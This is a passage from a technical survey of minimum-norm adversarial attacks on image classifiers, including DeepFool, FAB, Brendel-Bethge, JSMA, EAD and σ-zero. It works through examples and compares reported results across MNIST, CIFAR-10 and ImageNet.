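Under L1 the solution is soft thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by w and stops it there. With w = 0.1, the point (0.50, 0.48, 0.10) becomes (0.40, 0.38, 0). (The formula in the paper omits the absolute value, so as printed it would treat negative entries wrongly.)

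Under L∞ the solution is

u = v − (projection of v onto the L1 ball of radius w).

This is the same as capping every entry at a common level, chosen so that the total removed is w. For (0.50, 0.48, 0.10) with w = 0.1, that level is 0.44. The step takes 0.06 from the first entry and 0.04 from the second, giving (0.44, 0.44, 0.10).

A subgradient step of the same size would take the whole 0.10 from the first entry and give (0.40, 0.48, 0.10). The two large entries would then alternate, as before. The proximal step avoids this by lowering the first entry by 0.02, until it equals the second, and then splitting the remaining 0.08 equally between the two.

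Proximal steps do better in the earlier two-entry example, where the model errs once δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1. From (0.50, 0.43), subgradient descent entered a cycle whose only successful perturbation was 8% larger than the minimum. With proximal steps of the same size, both entries move to 0.475 and then rise together to 0.485, 0.495 and 0.505, where the attack succeeds at 1% above the minimum.

Then both fall back to 0.455 and start rising again. The entries no longer take turns, but the loss in that example still has a kink at the boundary, because the proximal step smooths out only the norm. This is a good reason for PDPGD to use a smooth loss. With a smooth convex loss, a fixed c and a small enough step, proximal gradient descent converges, and its error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With subgradients, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Neither guarantee covers a deep network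 with a changing c.

Carlini and Wagner's threshold penalty and the proximal step both shrink all the large entries together. The threshold penalty needs a schedule to set the cut-off above which entries count as large, while the proximal step recomputes its cut-off each time from the perturbation and w. The proximal step also leaves the largest entries equal, whereas the threshold penalty subtracts the same amount from each and so preserves the gaps between them. The extra computation for the proximal step is little more than sorting the entries, which is negligible compared with a pass through the network.

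### PDPGD's results by norm

Matyasko and Chau tested their attacks on three models each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Each run had 500 iterations from a random start. The new attacks had 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten on Restricted ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over the models and five radii, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

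| Norm | MNIST, new attack | MNIST, best rival | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-10, best rival | Restricted ImageNet, new attack | Restricted ImageNet, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 55.2% | 55.9% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| L2 | 33.1% | 34.7% | 35.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| L1 | 32.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 36.1% |
| L0 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 30.5% | 28.8% | 46.3% |

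The gains under L∞ were less than one point, and PGD with ten restarts was slightly stronger on Restricted ImageNet. Removing the oscillation made the L∞ norm usable as an objective, but the resulting attack was hardly better than good attacks that treat the norm as a limit.

The L1 and L0 gains are larger. On the MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, the mean L1 distance fell from 3.48 to 2.32, a reduction of a third (reported as 50% in the paper). The new attacks did worse in only one of 36 comparisons of mean distance. On Restricted ImageNet, an older L1 attack averaged 40.4, compared with their 47.9.

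However, the restarts require a lot of computation. A hundred runs of 500 iterations use about 100,000 queries per image. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under L2, DDN took 165 seconds, while the new attack took 1,157 seconds with ten restarts and 10,054 with 100. The new attack lowered average accuracy further, to 36.1% with ten restarts and 35.9% with 100, compared with 37.8% for DDN.

Cinà and colleagues capped every attack at 2,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD ranked first under L1 but scored only 39% of the best known result under L0. Scionis and colleagues include ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD in their attack ensembles, but replaced PDPGD's L0 proximal step with a different one.

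### One multiplier for every pixel

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, point out a flaw in PDPGD. It uses a version of Adam, which rescales the loss's gradient separately for each entry, but its proximal step applies one common weight to all entries. At the true minimum, the pull of the loss and the pull of the norm cancel. Rescaling only one of them changes where they cancel, so the search can converge to the wrong point even on a convex problem.

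The ALMA prox attack combines ALMA's multipliers with an L∞ proximal step that uses matching scales. This step also accounts for the pixel limits, while PDPGD clips the pixels afterwards.

ALMA prox is designed for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. A street scene of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about two million labels to change, each with its own constraint, and a binary search over two million penalty weights is infeasible. ALMA prox instead gives every pixel its own multiplier and updates them all in each iteration. It counts an attack as successful when 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified, and it gradually drops the 1% that are hardest to misclassify from the objective so that their multipliers don't keep growing and inflate the perturbation.

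On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the average L∞ distance was below 1/255 for every model tested. That is less than one brightness level, so rounding could erase much of the change.

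## Stepping towards the decision boundary

Some attacks estimate where the decision boundary lies and step straight to it, with no penalty weight or radius to adjust. DeepFool, the oldest of them, usually fools a network in fewer than three steps.

### One DeepFool step with three classes

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point. For each wrong class, it computes the margin between the correct class and that class, then divides it by the dual norm of the margin's gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary between the two classes. The attack steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process from there until the label changes.

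Suppose an image has two pixels, and the logits are 5 for the correct class, 4 for class B and 3.4 for class C.

| Wrong class | Margin | Gradient of the margin | L2 distance | L∞ distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (3, 4) | 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.6 | (10, 0) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Under L2, DeepFool steps towards class C because its boundary is nearer, although B has the higher score. The step is (−0.16, 0). Under L∞, B's boundary is nearer, and the step lowers both pixels by 0.143. In a deep network the gradients change over the course of the step, so afterwards the original class may still have the highest score, or a different class may be nearest.

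With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, and it is fast for the same reason. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, a small fraction of the L-BFGS attack's time, and produced slightly shorter perturbations. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds but needed perturbations five times as long.

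### A boundary point that is not the nearest

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. A curved margin shows why:

m(δ) = 1 − δ₁ − δ₁δ₂.

At the original image the gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool changes only the first pixel. It reaches the boundary at (1, 0) and stops. But the nearest boundary point is (0.72, 0.38), at a distance of 0.818, so DeepFool's perturbation is 22% longer than necessary.

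At the boundary point nearest the original image, the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. If it didn't, moving its endpoint along the boundary could shorten it. At (1, 0), the boundary's normal points along (1, 1), 45° from the perturbation. DeepFool doesn't check this angle, and it measures each step from the current point, so no part of its update moves the point back towards the original image.

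*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the normal to the decision boundary on three CIFAR-10 networks. The cosine was 0.89 (27°) on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger ones, where the perturbation was closer to parallel with the boundary than perpendicular to it. DeepFool also tended to overshoot. On one of the larger networks, many of its perturbations still fooled the model after being shrunk by almost a tenth.

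### SuperDeepFool's correction

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes and then projects the perturbation onto the gradient g at that point:

δ ← (δ·g / ‖g‖₂²) g.

This fixes the direction but usually pulls the image back across the boundary, so DeepFool runs again from there. On the curved margin, leaving out DeepFool's small overshoot, three rounds give:

| Round | DeepFool reaches | Length | Projection |
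|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.000 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.65, 0.55) | 0.851 | (0.749, 0.314) |
| 3 | (0.758, 0.319) | 0.823 | (0.708, 0.407) |

The third perturbation is within 1% of the minimum. The attack stops once a projected point itself fools the model. Near the optimum, the projection changes the perturbation so little that DeepFool's 2% overshoot is enough to keep the projected point across the decision boundary.

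On a small CIFAR-10 network, the correction reduced the median L2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Projecting after each DeepFool step reduced the distance only to 0.13. On the two larger networks, the cosines rose to 0.72 and 0.80, which still leaves angles of 44° and 37°.

The next table compares SuperDeepFool with other attacks. Each cell gives the median L2 distance, with the number of gradient computations in brackets.

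| Model | SuperDeepFool | ALMA | FMN | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.21 (82,667) |
| ImageNet, trained against L2 attacks | 0.80 (49) | 0.85 (100) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| MNIST, certified training | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) | no median |

SuperDeepFool is fast, but the claim that it consistently finds the smallest perturbations is less well supported. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 for FMN and 735 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Part of its lead in perturbation size comes from a final line search, which shortens the perturbation until it is just large enough to change the network's prediction. Without that search, its median on the CIFAR-10 network is 0.10, the same as ALMA's. On a network trained with DDN, ALMA did slightly better (0.71 against 0.73).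 For the MNIST model, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a DDN median of 1.46, whereas Rony, Granger and colleagues had found 0.97 on what appears to be the same network.

SuperDeepFool also decides for itself when to stop, so a user with computing time to spare can't simply run it for longer.

### FAB: staying close to the original image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack also builds on DeepFool's linear approximation, but it continues after finding an adversarial example. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) makes three main changes to DeepFool.

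DeepFool steps to the estimated boundary and then clips the pixels to their limits, which can undo part of the step. In the earlier linear example, with weights (3, 4) and pixel values of 0.3 and 0.1, the L2 step is (−0.12, −0.16). Clipping cuts it to (−0.12, −0.10), which leaves 0.24 of the margin. FAB instead steps to the nearest point that is both on the estimated boundary and within the pixel limits. In this example, that step is (−0.2, −0.1).

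FAB can project an image onto the estimated boundary under each of three norms. Under L1, it changes the pixel with the largest weight until that pixel reaches its limit, then moves on to the next. Under L2, it changes pixels in proportion to their weights, and under L∞, it changes them by equal amounts. In both cases, any pixel that reaches its limit stays there. The computation takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If no valid image lies on the estimated boundary, FAB moves to the valid image closest to that boundary.

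FAB also projects twice, once from the current point and once from the original image, and takes a weighted average of the two results. The second projection is the point on the estimated boundary closest to the original, so including it keeps the perturbation short. Its weight is

α = min( d_current / (d_current + d_original), 0.1 ),

where the two d's are the distances from each starting point to the estimated boundary. (On ImageNet images the cap is 0.05.) The weight shrinks as the search nears the boundary, because the linear estimate is reliable only close to the current point.

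After each success, FAB takes a backward step that shortens the perturbation by 10%, then approaches the boundary again. On the curved margin, with the 5% overshoot that Croce and Hein use on small images, the first four successful perturbations have lengths 1.05, 0.955, 0.902 and 0.871. The search moves along the boundary towards the minimum length of 0.818. At the end, three interpolation steps between the best adversarial example and the original image remove most of the remaining overshoot with little compute.

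The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five budgets. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Norm | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 58.8% | – | 46.1% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| L2 | 56.1% | 45.1% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| L1 | – | – | 49.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Much of the L2 gap comes from one model, an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks. At an L2 budget of 2, FAB reduced this network's accuracy to 0.2%, PGD to 57.8% and Carlini and Wagner's attack to 64.4%. Without this network, the average accuracy under L2 attacks is 39.6% for FAB, 40.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 43.0% for PGD.

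FAB did worse than PGD on the same network under L∞. At a budget of 0.35, the network's accuracy was 23.8% against FAB and 13.8% against PGD. PGD was also ahead on Restricted ImageNet, by about one point under L∞ and 1.5 under L2. But PGD needed a separate search for each of the five budgets. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took almost nine hours under L2 or L∞, while FAB took about three and a half.

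### Brendel-Bethge: following the boundary inwards

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts on the other side of the boundary, from the closest image that the model puts in another class. It finds the boundary by binary search, as FMN can, and follows it towards the original image.

With m for the logit margin at the current point and b for its gradient, each step s solves a small problem:

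minimise ‖δ + s‖_p
subject to b·s = −m, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r
and x + δ + s ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The first constraint keeps the image on the estimated boundary. (The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the step would double the margin instead of removing it.) The second constraint limits the step to a trust region, where the linear estimate should hold.

The Brendel-Bethge attack differs from the others in using a trust region. From (1, 0) on the curved margin, the closest point on the estimated boundary is (0.5, 0.5), where the true margin is still 0.25. SuperDeepFool moves all the way to that point and then has to return to the true boundary. FAB gives such a point a weight of at most 0.1 in its next step. A Brendel-Bethge step of length 0.2 leads to (0.859, 0.141), and a second leads to (0.750, 0.309), which is close to the optimum. Both points fall just short of the boundary, with a margin of about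 0.02, which the next step corrects.

The attack covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞ because only the quantity to minimise differs between norms. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived a solver for each norm.

The table shows their untargeted results on 1,000 images per model. The L∞ columns give accuracy under attack, and the L2 columns give median distance. "PGD" is the better result from ordinary PGD and a version that uses Adam.

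| Model | L∞, PGD | L∞, Brendel-Bethge | L2, Carlini-Wagner | L2, DDN | L2, Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 53.4% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, certified training | 72.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distilled | 31.3% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
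| ImageNet, ordinary | 50.2% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The largest L∞ gains were on the two ImageNet models, at budgets of 0.0015 and 0.0006. Both budgets are less than half a brightness level, so rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file would erase the changes. On the other four models, the gain was at most 4.3 points. Under L2, the clear improvements were on the two MNIST models with adversarial or certified training.

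The pattern was similar in targeted attacks. On the PGD-trained MNIST model, the median L2 distance was 1.70, compared with 4.79 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. PGD did better only on the model with logit pairing, where it reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 0.9%.

The L2 attack generally came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred iterations. Under L∞, PGD did slightly better at first, while the new attack was still searching for the boundary, but worse after about ten queries. These comparisons use the best settings for each number of queries, so a user who doesn't know those settings would need more queries.

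The attack's main setting is the size of the trust region. Making it 100 times too large or too small worsened the result by less than 15%, while a tenfold error in Carlini and Wagner's settings worsened it by almost 50%. The attack tolerates such errors under L2 and L∞, but Pintor and colleagues' tests showed that it is far more sensitive to its settings under L0.

### Misleading gradients

A good estimate of the distance to the decision boundary requires an accurate gradient. FAB avoids one common problem, which is sensitivity to the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 defence at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy. When they divided the logits by a million, it fell to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with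 a larger step. Under FAB, accuracy was 0.3% without any such adjustment.

Croce and Hein describe FAB as resistant to gradient masking in general, but their proof covers only rescaled or shifted logits. A gradient that points the wrong way will still send the step in the wrong direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that their attack has this weakness. They add that geometric attacks are harder to adapt to a particular defence than PGD, because an attacker can write a new loss for PGD.

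Brendel and colleagues' method stays near the boundary, where they expect gradients to be most informative. Attacks that start at the original image may first have to cross a flat region. The method's large gain on the PGD-trained MNIST model fits this explanation, which they did not test separately.

### The cost of a step and the choice of start

An attack that takes few steps can still need a lot of computation for each one. FAB makes three passes through the network per iteration and PGD makes two, so Cinà and colleagues warn that limiting iterations alone doesn't make a comparison fair. DeepFool and FAB also need a gradient for every class they consider, which adds up to heavy computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

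Croce and Hein's remedy is a targeted version of FAB. Each iteration computes only one gradient, for the boundary with a chosen class, but the attack accepts any misclassification. With the ten most likely classes as targets, it was almost always stronger than the ordinary version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but usually weaker on MNIST.

Solving the small optimisation problems also takes time. Brendel and colleagues say that their solver hardly affects the running time, but Pintor and colleagues found that FMN took much less time per query, which suggests otherwise. The size of the network may explain part of the disagreement, since Croce and Hein note that the projection takes little time compared with a pass through the model, unless the model is shallow.

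Brendel-Bethge needs an adversarial example to start from. For an untargeted attack, almost any image from another class will work, as will random noise or another attack's result. A targeted attack needs an input that the model already assigns to the target class. The starting point also influences which part of the boundary the search follows, and a single run can end at a poor local minimum. Using one run and one setting instead of five runs and eight settings made the results 15% to 19% worse. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack worsened by about the same amount.

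## Changing few pixels under the L0 and L1 norms

Changing an entry of the perturbation from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the L0 norm the same, so the norm's gradient is zero wherever it exists. The gradient doesn't exist where an entry is zero, because the norm jumps there.

If an attack minimised the L0 norm plus a weighted loss, the loss alone would determine the direction of gradient descent. In the two-pixel example, with margin 1 and weights (3, 4), gradient descent would move to (−0.12, −0.16), changing both pixels although changing one is enough. The hard part is choosing which pixels to change, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and there are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to pick 13 of them.

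### Adding pixels one pair at a time

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) was the first L0 attack, according to *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020). Papernot and colleagues designed it and later used it to test defensive distillation. It is a greedy, targeted attack that changes more and more pixels until the model outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels passes a limit.

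At each step, JSMA computes α, the rate at which the target class's logit changes as both pixels in a pair increase, and β, the sum of these rates for all the other logits. It does this for every pair of pixels and considers only those with a positive α and a negative β. It then picks the pair with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to an extreme value.

Suppose pixel A changes the target's logit at a rate of 5 and the others' at −1. The rates are 3 and −4 for pixel B, and 4 and 2 for pixel C.

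| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | −5 | 40 |
| A and C | 9 | 1 | excluded |
| B and C | 7 | −2 | 14 |

JSMA changes A and B. In one image task it succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input entries on average.

Adding up all the other logits is a crude measure because it weights every class equally. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA won't increase that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. Distillation makes all the logits much larger, which worsens the problem, and they say this is why the version of JSMA that uses logits fails on distilled networks.

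Searching over pairs of pixels is also slow. On ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels, it would take about 2³⁶ (nearly 70 billion) operations per step. Scoring single pixels instead makes the attack much less successful.

### Removing pixels: the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change and removes pixels from the free set:

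1. Run the L2 attack on the free pixels.
2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the loss's gradient at the adversarial example. This estimates how much of the drop in the loss came from that pixel.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest effect to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat from the last solution, until the L2 attack fails.

(The printed rule picks the lowest product of gradient and change. That product is negative for useful pixels, so the rule makes sense only if it compares sizes and ignores signs.)

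Both the size of a pixel's change and its gradient matter when choosing which pixel to freeze. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

As in the L∞ attack, each round finds the penalty weight c by doubling it from a very low value. Each round also starts from the last solution, which avoids most of the computation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the procedure took about as long as one L2 attack, but on ImageNet it was much slower.

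A linear example with three pixels shows how the elimination works and how it can go wrong. The margin is 1, the weights are (2, 3, 4), and the pixel values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the second and third pixels can't decrease by more than 0.2.

| Free pixels | L2 solution | Margin removed by each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (−0.07, −0.10, −0.14) | 0.14, 0.31, 0.55 |
| Second and third | (0, −0.12, −0.16) | 0, 0.36, 0.64 |
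| Third only | no solution | – |

The attack returns two changed pixels, and neither can be dropped because neither is enough alone. But lowering the first pixel by 0.5 would alone have removed the whole margin. The attack froze that pixel in the first round because its weight was the smallest. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this can happen when they call the result "minimal (but possibly not minimum)".

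### Thirteen pixels against 58

The table gives the mean number of changed pixels in targeted attacks. JSMA has two versions, one using logits and one using probabilities, and the table shows whichever did better. Every attack had a 100% success rate except JSMA on ImageNet, which never succeeded.

| Images and target class | Carlini-Wagner L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 45 |
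| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 |
| ImageNet, random | 410 | – |
| ImageNet, least likely | 5,200 | – |

For random targets on CIFAR-10, the new attack needed to change 13 pixels, or 1.3% of the image, and JSMA needed more than four times as many. It is slightly uncertain whether these are counts of whole pixels, because JSMA counts each colour value separately, and Carlini and Wagner say they relaxed their own rule of counting whole pixels when they compared the two attacks. This uncertainty doesn't affect MNIST, where the images are grey, and the new attack still needed only about a third as many pixels as JSMA there.

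On ImageNet, the new attack with random targets changed 410 of about 89,000 pixels, or 0.5%. The attack was two to ten times slower than Carlini and Wagner's own sped-up version of JSMA. Defensive distillation, which stopped JSMA, raised the mean number of changed pixels for random targets only from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

A better search also changed how the perturbations looked. Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to make a network classify an altered all-black image as each digit in turn, and the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits. Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their attack, and none of the ten digits was recognisable. JSMA had apparently added parts of the digits that weren't needed for the classification.

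### L1 as a convex stand-in

An attack can replace L0 with the L1 norm, which has a usable slope, instead of eliminating pixels one by one. For changes between −1 and 1, L1 is the closest convex function that never exceeds the count of changed pixels. For a single pixel, any such function is at most 0 when the change is 0 and at most 1 when the change is −1 or 1. Convexity then keeps it on or below the straight lines joining those points, which form the absolute value.

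The slope of L1 also explains why it produces sparse perturbations. For a change of 0.001, the squared L2 norm has a slope of only 0.002, so small changes remain. L1 has a slope of 1, the same as for a change of 0.5. Unless the loss has a steeper slope in the opposite direction, the change shrinks all the way to zero.

The smallest L1 perturbation can still change more pixels than necessary. In the three-pixel example, it lowers the third pixel by 0.2 and the second by 0.067, for a total of 0.267. The sparsest perturbation lowers only the first pixel, by 0.5.

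### Why subgradient steps never reach zero

A sparse attack leaves most entries of the perturbation at zero, where the absolute value has a kink. Suppose that raising an entry δ above zero lowers the loss term by 0.3 per unit but increases the L1 norm by 1 per unit. The objective for this entry is |δ| − 0.3δ, and its minimum is at zero.

With a step size of 0.1, a subgradient step lowers the entry by 0.07 when it is positive and raises it by 0.13 when it is negative. A shrinkage step, the proximal step for L1, first adds 0.03 to the entry to reduce the loss, then moves the entry towards zero by up to 0.1.

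| Step | Subgradient | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0 |

The subgradient search cycles endlessly through the same 20 values, none of which is zero. As under L∞, smaller steps reduce the jitter but don't eliminate it. If every entry of a CIFAR-10 image behaved this way, the L1 norm might be low, but the L0 norm would be 3,072. Shrinkage sets the entry to zero in one step and keeps it there, because the push of 0.03 is less than the 0.1 that shrinkage removes.

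### EAD, the elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built an attack on this step, four years before PDPGD used a similar one. It minimises

c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

where g is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The sum of L1 and squared L2 is called an elastic net, a penalty statisticians use to select variables in regression. With β = 0, the objective is the same as in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

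The two-pixel linear example shows what β does. These are the smallest perturbations under the elastic net that reach the boundary:

| β | Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.28 | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | (−0.08, −0.19) | 0.27 | 0.206 | 0.19 |
| 1 | (−0.04, −0.22) | 0.26 | 0.224 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | (0, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

As β rises, more of the change goes to the pixel with the larger weight, and from 1.5 upwards the first pixel doesn't change. The perturbation's L1 norm falls while its L2 and L∞ norms rise.

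Each iteration of EAD takes a gradient step on the loss and the squared L2 norm, then shrinks every change by β and clips the pixels to their valid range. Momentum speeds this up. EAD chooses c through nine rounds of search, as in Carlini and Wagner's code, and runs 1,000 iterations in each round. It returns the successful example with either the lowest elastic-net distortion or the lowest L1 distortion.

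EAD shrinks each pixel's change more than its objective implies. A standard proximal step would shrink it by β times the step size, but EAD shrinks it by β itself. At the initial step size of 0.01, this is equivalent to an L1 weight of 100β, and this effective weight grows as the step size falls.

Chen and colleagues also tried to minimise the elastic net with the tanh change of variables and Adam. On MNIST with random targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 distortion only from 22.5 to 22.3. With shrinkage, the same increase lowered it from 22.6 to 13.6. They attribute the failure to the inefficiency of subgradient methods. But at the same β, the L1 penalty was in effect at least 100 times weaker with the change of variables. A weight of 0.01 adds about 0.2 to a squared L2 norm of about 4, so even a perfect optimiser would have changed the result little. The jitter around zero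 is a real problem, but this comparison doesn't measure its effect.

### EAD's results

The main tests used 1,000 images from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, with β = 0.001. Each cell gives the mean L1 distortion for random targets, followed by the mean L∞ distortion.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 22.5 / 0.51 | 13.6 / 0.044 | 232 / 0.03 |
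| Iterative gradient method, L1 | 32.9 / 0.59 | 17.5 / 0.055 | 526 / 0.054 |
| EAD, lowest elastic net | 17.4 / 0.59 | 8.2 / 0.097 | 69 / 0.24 |
| EAD, lowest L1 | 14.1 / 0.77 | 6.1 / 0.17 | 41 / 0.29 |

All of these attacks succeeded every time, except that the iterative gradient method succeeded only 77% of the time on ImageNet. It was a weak baseline because it took only ten steps at each radius. The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack shows the effect of the L1 term more clearly. On ImageNet, EAD's L1 distortion was 82% lower than that attack's, and its largest single change was about ten times as large.

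A larger β doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, with the lowest-L1 rule, the mean fell to 5.2 at β = 0.005 but rose again to 6.6 at β = 0.05, because too much shrinkage removes changes that the attack needs.

EAD's examples also fooled another model more often than Carlini and Wagner's did. Chen and colleagues made examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one, varying the confidence parameter κ. The best success rate for random targets was 98.6% for EAD and 87.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the hardest targets, the rates were 87% and 30.5%. EAD's best result used longer perturbations, but length doesn't explain the whole gap, because at κ = 40 EAD's perturbations were slightly shorter in L2 than Carlini and Wagner's (4.8 against 5.0) and still fooled the distilled network 95% of the time.

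Chen and colleagues also suggest training networks on both kinds of example, but the evidence for this is thin. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the mean L2 distance rose from 1.97 to 2.47 after training on either kind alone, and to only 2.51 after training on both.

### σ-zero: a smooth count and a threshold

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, returned to the L0 norm itself and replaced the count with a smooth function:

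Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each entry contributes almost nothing if its change is tiny and almost 1 if its change is large.

| Change | Contribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.032 | 0.50 | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Unlike L1, this function hardly penalises making a large change larger. Its gradient is steepest for changes of about 0.02, which are the easiest to remove. The gradient flattens again very close to zero, so entries become tiny without disappearing. σ-zero therefore sets changes below a threshold τ to exactly zero.

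The attack minimises the smooth count, divided by the number of entries, plus the logit margin cut off at zero. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest entry.
2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1 and decays along a cosine schedule, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
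4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the model is now wrong, and lower it by the same amount if the model is right.
5. Save the perturbation if it fools the model with fewer changes than any before it.

σ-zero has no penalty weight to search for. While the model is right, the margin usually dominates the gradient. Once the model is wrong, the margin term is flat and only the count remains. Its gradient is very small, but dividing by the largest entry restores it to full size.

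Suppose that late in the two-pixel example the perturbation is (−0.20, −0.30), which fools the model, with step size η = 0.1 and threshold τ = 0.15. The smooth count has a slope of 0.24 at the first change and 0.07 at the second, which become 1 and 0.30 after dividing by the larger slope. The step reduces the sizes of the changes to 0.10 and 0.27. The first is now below the threshold, so it is set to zero, and the second is still enough to fool the model.

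The threshold accounts for most of the perturbation's sparsity. On one CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 colour values out of 3,072. With the smooth count alone, it changed 3,004. With a fixed threshold and no gradient rescaling, it changed 505. Rescaling the gradient reduced this to 32, while adapting the threshold instead reduced it to 65. With rescaling, adapting the threshold made almost no difference.

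The settings need little tuning. On an ImageNet model, the median stayed at 5 or 6 for every initial threshold from 0 to 0.5 and every σ from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1.

### σ-zero against its rivals

Cinà, Villani and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for 1,000 iterations on 18 models. They counted each colour value separately, so their figures aren't comparable with counts of whole pixels. Their medians include images the model already gets wrong, whose perturbation size counts as zero.

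Each cell below gives the median number of changed values, with the running time per image in brackets. The VFGA attack adds random noise to selected inputs.

| Attack | MNIST, attack-trained | CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10, L1-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, XCiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 48 (0.5 s) | 90 (1.9 s) | 800 (0.9 s) | 460 (4.1 s) | 572 (11 s) |
| VFGA | 57 (0.05 s) | 24 (0.6 s) | 51 (0.3 s) | 14 (1.2 s) | 66 (34 s) |
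| FMN | 24 (0.2 s) | 26 (0.6 s) | 52 (0.2 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 58 (4.3 s) |
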